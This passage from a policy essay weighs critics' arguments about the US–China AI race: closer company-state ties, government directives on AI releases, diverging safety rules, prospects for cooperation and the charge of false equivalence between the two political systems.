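Critics of the race have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic. The foundation also funded two of the think tanks that helped shape American thinking on export controls. The Chinese government also benefits when Americans doubt the race, and it has used the rivalry for its own purposes. He and Heeks cite research arguing that Beijing presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies and the public.

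### Whether racing makes the two systems more alike

Bequelin argues that the difference between China and the United States is increasingly one of "proportion rather than kind". Companies collect data to sell advertising, governments demand the same data to watch people, and AI makes it useful to both. His American examples include facial recognition by law enforcement, the mining of federal databases by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, and government requests for details of people who criticize the immigration police online. Other critics expect competition to make the two countries more alike by making research more secret, tying companies more closely to the state and weakening safety rules, though the evidence for these changes is uneven.

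**Closer ties between companies and the state** are the best documented. In *The Big AI State*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society, Chen (2026) argues that the Trump administration is coordinating the AI market while claiming to deregulate. The government reduces the financial risk of building data centers, opens foreign markets for American AI and buys shares in suppliers, including about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

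The companies have also become more willing to do military and security work for the state. OpenAI removed its ban on military uses of its tools in January 2024. Meta offered its Llama models for national security work that November, and Google dropped its long-standing promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. AI Now treats the race as a cause of this shift, though large defense contracts might have produced it anyway.

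**Government control over what companies release** has also increased, and fear of China seems to have played a part. On 12 June 2026, NBC News reported that Anthropic had suspended new models after a government directive. The next day, Semafor reported that the White House's export limits on the company were linked to concerns about Chinese access. That same week, CNBC reported that Meta had begun to undo its $2 billion deal for Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots, on Beijing's orders. Both governments were directing American AI companies with the rivalry in mind. The NSA's request for a pause in cryptography research six months later fits this pattern. These episodes are evidence of more secrecy and official discretion in Washington, but not of anyone censoring a model's political answers.

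**Safety rules** do not fit the convergence argument well. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and his adviser David Sacks cited DeepSeek's R1 as proof that Trump had been right. In September 2026 Trump again put the American lead ahead of tighter regulation. China kept adding rules during the same period. The two countries' safety rules have grown less alike because the race weakened federal regulation only in the US.

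The race could still weaken caution in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, attended a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the White House published its Action Plan. One Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. This is a single remark, and *Qiushi* has since printed its warning about human survival, so the subject has not become taboo.

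Most of what critics say about the future of cooperation is prediction. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing makes the fullest Chinese academic case in *Beyond the AI Race*. Xiao expects a race to reward speed, make it politically risky to share information and lead each government to see the other's precautions as attacks. AI adds another danger, because officials may be unable to tell a malfunction from a deliberate strike and will have little time to decide. Xiao recommends small steps such as exchanges on testing, joint exercises and ways to communicate about incidents. Xiao does not measure any of these effects, and the September agreement on an incident channel suggests that rivals can still take such a step, though using the channel in a crisis will be a harder test.

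Chinese state media give a more one-sided account. In the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin Qiang of Fudan University warns that an American "winner-takes-all approach" could make it harder to build common rules, and a foreign ministry spokesman condemns fear-mongering. Xin is an academic, but a state newspaper selected his quotes. Neither this article nor Xiao's piece mentions censorship, but Xiao writes about mistrust and misjudgment on both sides, while the Global Times blames Washington and presents China as developing and governing AI responsibly.

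The Cold War offers a partial test of the prediction that rivals come to resemble each other. In 1947 the US government began checking the loyalty of its employees, and thousands lost their jobs in the years that followed. It prosecuted Communist Party leaders for their beliefs and spied on civil rights activists. The Justice Department's China Initiative of 2018 to 2022, which He and Heeks discuss, revived some of that fear among scientists of Chinese descent. Yet the Supreme Court strengthened protection for radical speech during the rivalry, in 1957 and again in 1969, and Congress exposed the spying in 1975. Competition with the Soviet Union made the United States less free for a time, but it did not produce a Soviet system of government. That would have been little comfort to people who lost their careers in the 1950s, and their losses are a good reason to object to similar measures early.

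### The charge of false equivalence

Someone can reject the idea of a race between two camps and still think that the two political systems differ enormously. Whether there is a single contest, whether other countries must join a side, and whether citizens can resist their own government are separate questions. Critics who doubt the first two sometimes go on to suggest that there is no basis for choosing between the systems on the third. Edelman avoids this. He reports that Europeans fear dependence on both countries because both have used technology as a weapon, but he adds that the two countries have done so "in very different ways" and that he does not want to draw a parallel.

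Bequelin's essay contains the best evidence against its own conclusion. He writes that, by some estimates, the authorities in Xinjiang have detained up to 10% of the region's 11 million non-Han people. The United States has an unusually high imprisonment rate, but it is still below 1%. Even if the difference were only one of proportion, it would be large enough to decide where most people would rather live.

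Bequelin himself also describes a difference in kind between the two countries. He draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that a strong state needs a strong society to hold it in check. He finds hardly any such check in China, because the party controls the media and academia, forbids independent organizing and allows no challenge to its monopoly on power. In the United States, courts, newspapers and elections still provide one.

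Critics of the framing therefore have to concede that, of the two countries, only China legally requires companies to enforce political censorship, and that American companies can fight their government in court, as Anthropic did. American protections can shrink, as the critics of convergence warn, but that warning assumes the protections exist.

Critics of the race can speak more freely in the United States than in China. The published documents of an April 2025 hearing by a House of Representatives committee included AI Now's complaint that industry and national security officials were using China as an excuse to avoid regulation. A Tsinghua scholar who published an equally blunt account of how the Communist Party uses the race would take a serious personal risk.
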